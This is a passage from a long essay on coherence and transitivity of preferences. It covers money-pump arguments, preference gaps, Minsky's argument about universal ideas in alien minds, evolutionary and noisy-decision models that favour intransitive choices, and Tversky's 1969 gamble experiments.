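- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some probabilities p and q, both above 0 and below 1, give pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y if and only if the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of u over its outcomes. The function u is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

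The theorem describes agents who satisfy the axioms, but it gives nobody a reason to satisfy them and doesn't involve money, losses or traders. Gustafsson gives an example of someone who violates continuity: she prefers two candy bars to one, but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. The theorem implies only that no utility function of this kind represents her preferences.

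Each axiom needs a separate argument to show that an agent must satisfy it. Gustafsson's money pump for the independence axiom uses a coin toss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a ticket that pays B on heads and C on tails to one that pays A on heads and C on tails. She holds the first ticket. If the coin lands heads, a trader will offer her A for B, and she knows she will accept, so she in effect holds the second ticket, which she likes less. If she prefers the first ticket strongly enough, she will pay a small fee now to stop the trader from making the offer, and so pays for a ticket she could have kept for free.

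For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed sum to change her prospects by an arbitrarily small probability. The trader's gain is not certain, because there is a tiny chance that he will have to hand something over. The arguments also depend on one another. Gustafsson's case for full transitivity, which covers indifference as well as strict cycles, assumes completeness. His cases for the full independence axiom and for continuity assume both completeness and full transitivity. If completeness fails, the argument against strict cycles still works, but much of the rest does not.

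The theorem also rules out little behaviour unless we restrict what counts as an outcome. Suppose someone trades A for C, C for B and B for A for the rest of her life. If we assign utility 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other, she is maximising expected utility.

### Preferences with gaps

A gap in an agent's preferences differs from indifference in how she responds to a small bonus. If she is indifferent between a boat and a piano, adding a small bonus to the boat would make her prefer it, but if she has a gap, she may still be unable to rank the two.

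Gustafsson defines a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so an agent can have preferences between options it has never compared. He compares this to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. A limited mind could therefore have complete preferences. It has a gap in its preferences only if comparing two options would fail to produce a ranking.

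A simple money pump can exploit a preference gap, where an agent neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them. Suppose she has such a gap between a boat and a piano, and owns the boat. She may swap it for the piano because she doesn't prefer the boat. She may then swap the piano for the boat minus $1, because losing $1 isn't enough to make her prefer the piano. She now has her original boat and $1 less. But she could have refused either trade, so the pump doesn't force her to lose money.

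The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in "There are no coherence theorems" (2023) that an agent with gaps never has to lose in this way. He says that, contrary to a common claim, no theorem proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk ending up worse off than she needed to be. An agent with gaps can protect herself by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the boat for the piano, she has turned down the boat, so she refuses the boat less 1.

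She can always follow the rule when each offer is to keep what she has or swap it. To see why, suppose she now holds H and has not turned down anything she prefers to it. A trader then offers her N in exchange for H.

- If she prefers N to H, she can accept. If she had turned down some X that she preferred to N, then by transitivity she would also prefer X to H, and we supposed that there is no such X.
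- If she doesn't prefer N to H, she can keep H.

Either way, she has turned down nothing that she prefers to what she holds, and she has never acted against a preference. The proof uses the transitivity of strict preference but not completeness, so an agent can have gaps in her preferences and still be safe from pumps of this sort. This protection isn't available to an agent whose strict preferences are cyclic.

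Gustafsson has designed a pump that would force an agent with gaps to pay if she ignored past offers. She owns the boat and receives up to four offers:

1. Pay 1 and keep the boat.
2. Pay 2 and keep the boat.
3. Swap the boat for the piano.
4. Swap the boat for the piano less 1.

At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with the piano less 1, which is worse than the piano, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the piano. A cautious agent takes the piano. At the second offer, she is then choosing between the boat less 2 and the piano, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with the boat less 2, so the cautious agent pays 1.

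Thornley's rule blocks this. Once she has refused the piano, she will not take the piano minus 1, and once she has refused the boat minus 1, she will not take the boat minus 2. She can safely turn down both requests for money.

Gustafsson replies that the rule gives weight to something that no longer matters. When the agent faces the fourth offer, the piano at full value is no longer available, and only the remaining options should guide her. If she has no preference between them, he sees nothing irrational in taking the worse piano. But Thornley needs only the claim that she may follow the rule, not that she would be irrational to break it. So an agent that remembers what it has turned down can have gaps in its preferences without being money-pumped.

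Another reply is that the rule can make an agent miss gains. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets the boat or the piano. If she gets the boat, a trader will offer her the piano plus 1, and if she gets the piano, he will offer her the boat plus 1. The rule allows her to keep what she has in both cases, which gives her an even chance of the boat or the piano. If she planned to swap in both cases, she would have an even chance of the boat plus 1 or the piano plus 1, which is better. John Wentworth and David Lorell similarly argue that agents with gaps can gain by committing in advance. An agent who commits to swapping will choose as if she ranked the boat and the piano equally. Planning ahead under uncertainty therefore gives an agent some reason to choose as if she had no gaps, although a trader cannot use them to take her money.

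### Whether value itself is transitive

The money-pump argument starts from an agent's preferences, whatever they are. Some philosophers think that "better than" may not be transitive. If so, someone who ranked everything correctly would have preferences that a trader could exploit. Larry Temkin makes the best-known case for this view in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). In one of his examples, someone is choosing a fireplace for a new house. An $800 fireplace seems better than none, and the added comfort of an $1,100 fireplace seems worth the extra $300. But having no fireplace seems better than spending $1,100 on one.

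Temkin traces such cycles to the idea that value is essentially comparative, meaning that which factors matter, or how much they matter, depends on what we compare an option with. On the alternative view, each option's value depends only on its own features. If we can express that value as a single number, betterness must be transitive.

In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz shows that fixed values guarantee transitivity only if we also assume that they reduce to a single number. He imagines scoring three philosophers' work for depth, elegance and funniness.

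| Philosopher | Depth | Elegance | Funniness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Ellie | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Fumi | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If we add the scores, Dina comes first, Ellie second and Fumi third. But we could instead compare two works at a time and prefer the one that is better in most respects, which is the rule the animal used to choose between shelters. Then Dina beats Ellie, Ellie beats Fumi, and Fumi beats Dina, although nobody's scores changed between comparisons.

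Muñoz doesn't believe in majority rule for values, because it ignores the size of differences. Fumi would still beat Dina if we multiplied Dina's depth by a million. But he finds more plausible rules that have the same effect. One such rule ranks populations by total welfare when their quality of life is similar, and by quality when the gap is very large. In a series of 100 populations, each could be ten times larger than the one before, with slightly less good lives, so that quality falls from 100 in the first to 1 in the last. Under this rule, each population is better than the one before, but the first is better than the last.

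In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield replies to Temkin that if value depends on comparison, the result could be gaps in the ranking instead of cycles. He invents the relation "more fleepish" as an example. One object is more fleepish than another if it is at least two inches taller, and if neither is, the two are unranked. No object has a degree of fleepishness of its own, but the relation is transitive. He adds that Temkin's cycles come from combining judgements about different sets of alternatives, and that the ranking within any fixed set may still be transitive. If we must give up either transitivity or completeness, he would give up completeness. An agent with gaps needs only an extra rule for choosing between unranked options, such as keeping what she has, while an agent with a cycle may have to act against her own preferences to escape a pump.

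These replies work well against Temkin's argument, but they don't remove Muñoz's cycle, which appears even when the set of alternatives is fixed. To reject the cycle, we have to reject majority rule as the way to combine the scores. Muñoz's complaint that majority rule ignores the size of differences is a good reason to do so for human values. But if a mind could tell which of two things was deeper or funnier, but not by how much, it would have no information about size to ignore, and majority rule might be a natural way for it to choose.

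### Would an incoherent agent want to become coherent?

The researcher Katja Grace has asked whether an agent who is convinced that her preferences are cyclic, and that a trader could exploit them, has more reason to become coherent than to become less so. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, would swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, and each swap would seem fair to her. If we follow such chains far enough, she seems to be indifferent between any two sums of money. It is then unclear why she should mind being $1 poorer, or why she should prefer becoming coherent, which would prevent the loss, to becoming even less coherent.

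One answer is that the chain shows this only if indifference is transitive. Asked directly, she would presumably rather have $10 than $9. If she rejects transitivity, she has no reason to let the chain overrule that judgement, so the loss is real for her. If she accepts transitivity, she already has a reason to change her preferences.

A second answer is that coherent preferences are more stable. A coherent agent will usually see a change in her preferences as a threat to what she now wants, and will resist it. An incoherent agent has less reason to resist, since some of her preferences may favour a given change while others oppose it. If agents can revise themselves, their preferences might therefore drift until they are coherent and then stay that way. This is a prediction about how agents would change, and it doesn't give any agent a reason to become coherent.

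An agent who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A must give up at least one of these preferences to break the cycle, but the money-pump argument doesn't help her choose which. Dropping the third leaves A at the top, dropping the first leaves B there, and dropping the second leaves C. Three agents could therefore start with the same cycle, all adopt transitive preferences, and end up with different favourites.

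### When the pressure applies

Gustafsson holds that an agent's likelihood of meeting a money pump makes no difference to whether her preferences are rational. If they would force her into an irrational choice in some possible situation, they are irrational now, because her rationality should not depend on luck. But the likelihood matters a great deal for predicting how other minds will choose. Suppose an agent with cyclic preferences meets a successful pump once in 1,000 decisions and loses 3 each time, an average of 0.003 per decision. If it would lose 0.01 per decision by checking its preferences for consistency, it does better to leave them cyclic.

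Cyclic preferences can harm an agent even when no one trades with it. An animal that preferred feeding ground B to A, C to B, and A to C would keep walking between them and use up energy with every move. But a spore that settles in one place for life never makes a second choice, and a colony that had all the energy it could use might not be harmed by the walking. Something that enjoyed moving for its own sake would benefit from the energy it used. Even when a cycle is harmful, natural selection may preserve the habit that produces it if that habit brings larger benefits elsewhere.

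A mind may also face more pressure to make some of its preferences transitive than others. The pressure is strongest where choices recur, can be reversed, and use up something the agent needs. A mind might therefore have transitive preferences about food and shelter but cyclic ones about poems, extinct species or the distant future, because it has never had to trade one such option for another.

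## What models of search and natural selection predict

A trader can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences, but how common such agents are depends on how minds come about. Evolution and learning are both kinds of search, which try many possibilities and keep some. If nearly every search comes across certain ideas early, minds with separate origins may share them. Minsky used this possibility to argue that aliens would think like us.

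He uses "intelligence" in the usual sense of the ability to solve hard problems, such as those a species must solve to build spaceships. This includes solving them quickly. Evolution took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people took a few hundred person-years. On this view, engineers are intelligent, but the coral animals that build reefs larger than the pyramids are not. His argument therefore covers only minds that solve new problems quickly.

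### Minsky's two principles

His economics principle is that every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, because it has limited space, time and materials to manage. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets of them. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. If it instead groups some of the features into an object, such as a snake, it can use what it knows about snakes in a place it has never seen.

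Thinking in terms of causes helps with planning. When many small influences combine to produce a change, the number of combinations grows exponentially, and no animal can keep track of them all. It does better to look for the few features that make most of the difference, which is roughly what we do when we call something a cause. For goals, Minsky relies on the General Problem Solver, a theory Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. In their method, a problem-solver replaces a hard problem with easier ones and checks whether each action brings the goal closer. Minsky admits he cannot prove every problem-solver must work this way, but he knows of no other idea as powerful.

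In the essay, Minsky imagines a critic who asks why aliens could not perceive a scene as a whole, without cutting it into things. He replies that this would be inefficient. A memory that worked like a hologram would make it easy to check whether one picture contained another, but very hard to work out how two parts of a picture were related. This is a good reason to expect any mind to break situations into reusable parts, but a weaker reason to expect all minds to use the same parts. For example, a creature that lived by smell might treat a drifting scent as one thing, and the fox and the wind that produced it as details.

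The more surprising sparseness principle holds that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, the things will tend to be identical. There are only a few short sets of rules, and each has an enormous number of consequences. If we change one consequence slightly, usually no slightly different short set of rules produces the new version. Anything similar to one of the simplest ideas is therefore usually far more complicated.

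Minsky's example is arithmetic. If we try to remove the number 4, we still need an answer to 2 + 2. If we choose 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once everything works again, we have only renamed the numbers. If we instead make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 equals 0, and 4 + 5 equals 3. Minsky says that such a system is useless for keeping track of real things. It would be a poor way to count sheep, but his claim is too strong, because we would use this system to keep track of a market held every sixth day.

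As a schoolboy he also spent days looking for numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus, and concluded that they don't exist. But a consistent system does exist if the signs multiply in a cycle and equal amounts of all three cancel out. This system is the complex numbers in another notation, so the exception fits his principle quite well.

### The search through the simplest machines

Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow tested the idea by going through the simplest possible computers one at a time. They used Turing machines, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a fixed number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state. For any calculation that a modern computer can carry out,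 there is a Turing machine that can do it too.

The number of machines grows very fast. Suppose each square is either blank or marked, and a machine has *n* working states and a halting state. Each rule then allows 2 symbols, 2 directions and *n* + 1 next states, or 4(*n* + 1) possibilities, and the machine needs 2*n* rules. That makes (4(*n* + 1))²ⁿ machines:

| Working states | Possible machines |
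|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 20,736 |
| 3 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 25,600,000,000 |

Minsky and Bobrow examined the first few thousand of their machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all kept lengthening a string of symbols by one, which Minsky describes as a kind of counting.

We can check the smallest case by hand. A one-state machine that starts on a blank tape uses only its rule for blank squares, and there are eight such rules. Four halt the machine after one step. Two make it move along the tape forever without writing anything. The other two make it count, adding one mark to a row at each step. Each of these rules can be combined with eight rules for marked squares, which the machine never uses. So of the 64 possible machines, 32 halt, 16 move forever without writing, and 16 count, all 16 in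 the same way.

Minsky expected other ways of counting to appear only much later in the search, in machines so complicated that a growing mind would already have met the simple way of counting many times. This would explain why people who differ in so much else agree perfectly about numbers.

The result is striking, but "counting" overstates what these machines do. They repeat the same step, as a heart does without any idea of number, and never compare two rows, add them together, or stop at a chosen length. The search makes it likely that the raw material of arithmetic will appear in a growing mind. It is much weaker evidence that the mind will notice this material, find a use for it, or go on to ask which numbers are prime.

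### Simple in which language?

An idea that has a short description in one language may need a long one in another. A Turing machine has an endless tape and a head that moves one square at a time, so it can easily extend a row of symbols. A different kind of machine might make other operations easy, such as blending two patterns or finding the nearest match to a stored example.

Let K(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *x*. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes K(*x*) by at most a constant *c*, because we can write an interpreter for either language in the other. The constant depends on the two languages but not on *x*. Suppose *c* is 100 bits. If two ideas have lengths of 1,000 and 2,000 bits in our language, the first is also shorter in the other language. If their lengths are 10 and 30 bits, the order could be reversed. The choice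 of language therefore matters most for the simplest ideas, which are the ones the sparseness principle is about.

Minsky's reading list includes AM, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that discovered many principles of arithmetic through a kind of evolutionary search. But in 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of its success to Lisp, the language Lenat had written it in. Small changes to a short Lisp program that defines a mathematical concept often produce another mathematical concept, so Lenat had, without quite intending to, given AM a search space full of mathematics.

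Counting probably survives this objection better than Minsky's other ideas do, because almost any system that can repeat a step and leave a trace will produce a growing row of traces. Nobody has run a similar search for objects, causes or goals. Minsky also concedes that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. People find it easy to stand on two feet, for instance, only because they have complex machinery for it.

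Bodies and habitats may also affect which ideas a mind reaches. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in an essay for the same 1985 volume, imagined creatures like jellyfish in a soupy sea, with few solid objects to count or measure. They might compare quantities without using numbers, and their geometry might describe flexible shapes instead of fixed lengths. Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner raise similar doubts about physics in *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025). Even if the laws of physics are the same everywhere, aliens might sense different parts of the world and ask different questions about it.

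Minsky has a partial answer to Rescher. A jellyfish with nothing to count outside itself still has to spend time and energy, and he thinks that whatever mental machinery tracks this spending could serve as "universal currency" between minds. But he accepts that his arguments may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when a species is still concerned with surviving and controlling its surroundings. We might not be able to understand what a much older mind cared about.

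### Would a search find transitive preferences?

Minsky includes utility among the ideas he expects to be nearly universal. His principles give this some support, because a ranking is a compact way to store choices.

Ten options form 45 pairs. A mind that stored a separate choice for each pair would need 45 bits, and there are about 35 trillion possible sets of choices. Only 3,628,800 of them, or about one in 9.7 million, fit a ranking from first to tenth, so a search that filled in the choices at random would hardly ever produce a transitive set. But a ranking takes only about 22 bits to store, and the difference grows with the number of options. For a thousand options, a ranking takes about 8,500 bits and a full list of pairs takes 499,500. A search that tries short programs first should therefore soon find the rule "give each option a score and choose the one with the higher score".

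It should also find some short rules that lead to cycles. "Take whichever is better in more respects" is about as simple, and it led the animal choosing between shelters into a cycle. Sparseness favours short rules, whether or not they are transitive. Which of these rules a mind keeps will depend on how well they work.

### How natural selection can favour a cycle

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that an animal shaped to maximise its fitness, roughly the number of descendants it can expect to leave, can have intransitive preferences. This is surprising because fitness is a number, and always taking the option with the higher fitness would seem to make preferences transitive. In their model, an animal tries to survive the winter by choosing between foraging options that differ in the chance of finding food and the risk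 of meeting a predator. As Veit (2024) describes the result in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, the best strategy includes cyclic choices when the animal's energy reserves are neither high nor nearly exhausted.

A smaller model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An animal needs one meal in the next two days. Once it has eaten, it stays safely in its burrow, and if it has not eaten by the end of the second day it starves. There are three foods:

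- Roots: no risk from predators and a 20% chance of a meal.
- Berries: a 10% risk of being killed and, if it survives, a 50% chance of a meal.
- Fish: a 15% risk of being killed and, if it survives, a certain meal.

Only two of the foods grow or live in any one place, and the same two will be there tomorrow. On the second day, a hungry animal should take the food that gives it the best chance of both escaping predators and eating. That chance is 20% for roots, 45% for berries and 85% for fish. Call the best available figure V. If a food has a chance *s* of leaving the animal alive and a chance *p* of then giving it a meal, choosing that food on the first day gives a total chance of survival of

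*s* × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × V].

| Foods in the place | Survival if it starts with the first | Survival if it starts with the second |
|---|---|---|
| Roots, berries | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 56% | 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 65.25% |
| Berries, fish | 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 83.25% | 85% |
| Fish, roots | 85% | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 88% |

The animal should choose berries over roots, fish over berries, and roots over fish. Its hunger is the same in every case, unlike that of Veit's diner, who takes a steak, then a salad, then peaches because he has already eaten the steak. The animal's choices form a cycle because the food it does not choose remains available as a fallback. When the fallback is fish, it can risk trying roots first. When the fallback is berries, a day spent on roots is wasted. Houston and colleagues likewise describe the unchosen option as insurance against a run of bad luck.

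In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) found a similar effect for options that may vanish or reappear. An animal that stops to eat one item may miss a better one. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares this to a developer who renovates one house at a time. Even if she would choose one house over another when only those two were available, she cannot rule out the second, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate and a third may come up for sale.

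### Cycles that disappear and cycles that remain

The economist Herbert Gintis replies in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (Nature News, 2014) that the choices only seem intransitive, because there are really more than three options. He is right about the hungry animal. It chooses between "roots today, with fish to fall back on", which gives it an 88% chance of survival, and "fish today", which gives it 85%, rather than between roots and fish alone. If we list every option in this way, its choices fit a single ranking by chance of survival. A trader could not exploit it, since it would never pay to move to a place where it was more likely to die.

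However, we can make any cycle disappear by describing the options finely enough. A fair test is to hold the future fixed and see whether the cycle remains. Suppose the animal learns that fish will be available tomorrow whatever it does today. Its chances are then 88% if it starts with roots, 85% with fish and 83.25% with berries, and its choices follow that order. If only berries will be available tomorrow, the order is fish, berries, roots. The ranking depends on what will be available tomorrow, but there is no cycle once that is fixed.

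Animals may fail this test for the uninteresting reason that a rule that works in the wild can do badly in a laboratory, where the options do not come and go as they normally would. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, stress that selection acts on how well a rule performs. An experimenter could offer fish and roots just once, then feed the animal anyway. If it behaved as though both foods would be there tomorrow, she would record a cycle in its choices, even though its rule never produces a harmful cycle in its natural habitat.

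Veit reports Samir Okasha's view that we should judge whole strategies, not single choices, as rational or irrational. This makes sense for the hungry animal, whose strategy is the best one available. Someone predicting the behaviour of an unfamiliar mind may therefore think a maximiser is inconsistent until they know what it expects to happen next.

### When noise makes cycles useful

Some cycles remain even when the future is fixed. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, studied a rule they call selective integration. In their model, a person compares two options one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each. She gives less weight to the lower value by multiplying it by 1 − *w* before adding it. If *w* is 0, she adds everything up without losing any information.

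Suppose three holidays have these scores:

| Holiday | Price | Weather | Culture | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

If *w* is 0.5, she halves the lower score each time. Comparing A with B, she gets 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 for A and 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5 for B, so she prefers A. By the same arithmetic she prefers B to C and C to A.

The experiments used moving sequences of bars instead of holidays. In one, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars each and chose the stream with the higher average. When the averages were equal, they chose the stream that more often had the taller bar 61 to 63% of the time, for each pair in the cycle. In another, with 21 people, each option was a job candidate with three scores. Eleven people had a significant cycle, meaning they chose A over B, B over C, and C over A more than half the time. Only three did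 under a stricter test, which the researchers consider too conservative for this task. A slower presentation gave a similar result, so people didn't choose this way just because they were rushed.

Throwing away information helps a person choose well because brains are noisy. Some random error enters early, when she perceives each value, and some enters late, when she adds the values up. Suppose the true scores on three attributes are 6, 5 and 4 for one option and 5, 4 and 5 for another. The sums are 15 and 14, a gap of 1. If late noise shifts the gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3, she picks the better option about 63% of the time. If she halves the lower score on each attribute, the totals are 13 and 9.5. The gap is now 3.5, and she picks the better option about 88% of the time.

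The rule can also lead her to choose the worse option. With scores of 8, 4 and 4 against 5, 5 and 5, the first option has the higher sum, but the second scores higher after discounting. In simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, the rule helped more than it harmed whenever there was enough late noise, and the best value of *w* rose as late noise increased. People whose choices suggested more late noise also discounted more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81 in the four experiments. A later analysis, *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, found a similar relationship.

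This is the best example so far of a cycle that a well-designed mind might have. The options stay the same whatever they are compared with, so describing them more fully won't remove the cycle. But the cycle depends on the hardware. With no late noise, the best value of *w* is 0 and the cycle disappears. The researchers acknowledge that a brain could do better still by amplifying both values equally, if it could amplify them enough to drown out the noise, but they assume that brains don't have enough energy to do this. A mind made of more reliable parts would have no reason to follow the rule, and even a mind with noisier parts might not need it if it had plenty of energy.

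*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) defends a different inconsistency in a similar way. Most people find it hard to choose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, which are both worth about $10 on average. If we add a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both probability and prize, more people choose the first. If we instead add a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both respects, more choose the second. The added gamble changes people's choices even though nobody has any reason to take it.

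The added gamble gives useful information to someone who cannot calculate exactly. Suppose she knows only that the first of three gambles is better than the third. Three orders remain possible, and the first gamble ranks above the second in two of them, so its chance of being better than the second rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Howes and colleagues' model combines rough calculations with comparisons of this sort, and it earns more on average than a model that uses the calculations alone. The resulting preference reversal is not a cycle, but it breaks the related rule that adding an option should not change the order of the others. A mind that could calculate the averages exactly would learn nothing from the added gamble about how the other two rank.

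### Limits that any mind has

Resource rationality is the best use of limited computation. A theorist who applies the idea doesn't ask what a perfect reasoner would do. She asks which procedure would work best for a mind that has to run on particular hardware in a particular environment. In symbols, let M be the set of procedures the hardware can run, U(*m*) the value of the results that procedure *m* produces, and C(*m*) the cost of running it. The resource-rational procedure is the *m* in M with the highest value of

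E[U(*m*)] − C(*m*),

where E stands for the average over the situations the mind will meet. Two minds can have different best procedures because they want different things, live in different places, can run different procedures, or pay different prices for them.

Some human shortcuts, such as stopping a search before examining every option, follow from limits that any physical mind has. Suppose options have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a mind must decide in advance how many to examine before taking the best. The best of *n* options has an average value of *n*/(*n* + 1), so examining one more adds 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). If examining each option takes effort worth 0.01 on the same scale, the mind should examine 9 options. If the effort is worth 0.0001, it should examine 99. A mind that needs a hundredth of the effort will therefore look further but still stop, and only a mind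 that needed no effort would have no use for the shortcut.

Any reasoning mind would probably also arrive at Minsky's objects and subgoals, because the number of combinations soon exceeds what any finite memory can hold. A very large computer may be able to handle a quadrillion subsets of features, but 300 features have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Almost any mind with many options would also likely benefit from storing a score for each one, and choosing by score makes its choices transitive.

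Other shortcuts seem specific to brains. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, can attend to only one thing at a time, and cannot copy what they know directly into someone else's brain. Selective integration is a response to noise that arises partway through a decision, so we should expect it in other creatures with noisy nervous systems, wherever they evolved, but not in minds generally.

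Mental shortcuts that save effort can be hard to identify, because some habits that look like them exist for other reasons. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues distinguish biased thinking from biased results in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, and argue that biased thinking can be optimal. A deer that always overestimates the chance of a wolf may run away exactly as often as it should, because being eaten is much worse than missing a mouthful of grass.

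Probability matching is more puzzling. People who guess a series of random events often guess each outcome about as often as it occurs, though they would be right more often if they always guessed the most common one. *To maximize or randomize?* reviews a model by Brennan and Lo in which selection produces this habit even when brainpower is not limited. Suppose a valley stays dry in three years out of four. In dry years, each parent that nests in the valley raises three young, and those on the hill raise none. In the other years the valley floods, and only nests on the hill succeed. Parents live for one season. A parent would raise more young on average in the valley, but a lineage that always nested there would die out in the first flood. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run sends three-quarters of its members to the valley and a quarter to the hill.

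This habit results from how selection works when everyone faces the same risk at once. An alien species that evolved in a changeable environment might have it, however powerful its brain, but a designed mind, or one that had no offspring, might not. So to predict all of a mind's habits, we need to know what process produced it as well as the limits on its computation.

### Is rationality more like momentum or fitness?

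The researcher Richard Ngo illustrates the dispute by comparing momentum with biological fitness. Momentum has a precise equation and applies to everything that moves. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no simple equation gives an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on its whole body and environment. Ngo calls the view that rationality is more like momentum "realism about rationality". People who hold this view tend to think that there is an ideal decision theory, and that contradictory preferences are very bad even for someone good at avoiding money pumps.

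Ngo is sceptical of this view, mainly because the intelligence we can observe is messy. He recounts an argument with a friend about whether it is acceptable for moral preferences to contradict each other. The friend said that accepting a contradiction would be like having an intuition that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and adopting it as an axiom. Ngo thought it was more like having tastes in food and also wanting those tastes to be consistent. If the tastes are strong enough, one may ignore that wish. The friend expected a contradiction to wreck the thinking of a much more intelligent mind, but Ngo could imagine such a mind still being made of loosely connected parts, as ours are.

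Fitness isn't always transitive either, which makes it a better comparison than it may seem. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports a test on groups of three competing strains. If we know how much fitter each of two strains is than a third, subtraction should tell us how the two compare. For several combinations this prediction was clearly wrong, typically by around 20%, because a strain's success depended on which others were present. Veit recalls a similar example from the economist Paul Anand. Davidson had compared preference to length, which has to be transitive. Anand compared it to a sports league, where a weak team may have the right players to beat the champions.

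In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Abram Demski agreed that rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, but saw this as no reason to give up on a theory of it. Biologists cannot calculate a particular bird's fitness from its parts, but they still have a theory of evolution and further theories built on it, such as kin selection, which explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. Vanessa Kosoy made a related point using geography. We don't expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but we can hope for a fairly simple theory of which continents are possible on any planet. Similarly, there may be a simple theory of possible minds even if human minds are full of accidents.

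Another participant doubted even this, because algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. The method students learn for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Methods that take about *n*²·⁸ steps are more complicated, and those that take about *n*²·⁴ are much more complicated. This is a serious problem for extending Minsky's argument to very advanced minds. Sparseness gives us reason to expect different minds to find the same first method, but if the better methods are long, there may be many of them, and minds could become less alike as they improve. Kosoy replied that we could still have a simple theory of how hard it is to find better methods and how good the best can be.

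On transitivity, the models fit Kosoy's picture better than either extreme. They support some general relations, but not a law that all minds, or even all successful ones, have transitive preferences. The best amount of discounting rises with late noise, whatever the mind is made of, and the value of trying a safe option first rises with the quality of the fallback. These relations give the direction of an effect, but not its size. To predict a particular mind's choices, we would also need to know how noisy it is, what resources it uses to compute, and what it expects to happen later.

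## Choice experiments with people and other organisms

By 1969 at least seven studies had looked for people who reliably preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, and none had found a significant violation of transitivity. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) instead started from a rule that would produce such cycles, then designed options to reveal them in the choices of anyone who used it.

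### Tversky's five gambles

Each gamble offered a chance of one prize, and otherwise nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed one gamble, with the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. Nobody could calculate a gamble's average payoff from the card, and the discs of neighbouring gambles looked much alike. Tversky expected some people to ignore such small differences in chance and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when the difference was big enough to notice.

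Suppose a person ignores any difference of 2/24 or less:

| Difference in chance | Pairs | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | a and b, b and c, c and d, d and e | the larger prize |
| 2/24 | a and c, b and d, c and e | the larger prize |
| 3/24 | a and d, b and e | the better chance |
| 4/24 | a and e | the better chance |

She prefers gamble a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e, but she prefers e to a. Her preferences also contain shorter cycles, such as a over b, b over d, and d over a. She prefers each gamble to exactly two of the others, so she has no favourite, and five of the ten possible triples are cyclic, which is the maximum for five options.

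Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session, where they chose three times between the gambles in each neighbouring pair and three times between a and e. He asked back the eight who preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. They came once a week for five weeks and made each of the ten comparisons 20 times in all. Tversky mixed in choices between other gambles so that the students would not remember their earlier answers. The students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

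One participant took a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but took e over a 85% of the time. This person's usual choice matched the table above in all ten pairs. Six of the eight participants had cycles in their usual choices, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. Five of those six departed significantly from transitivity by his test.

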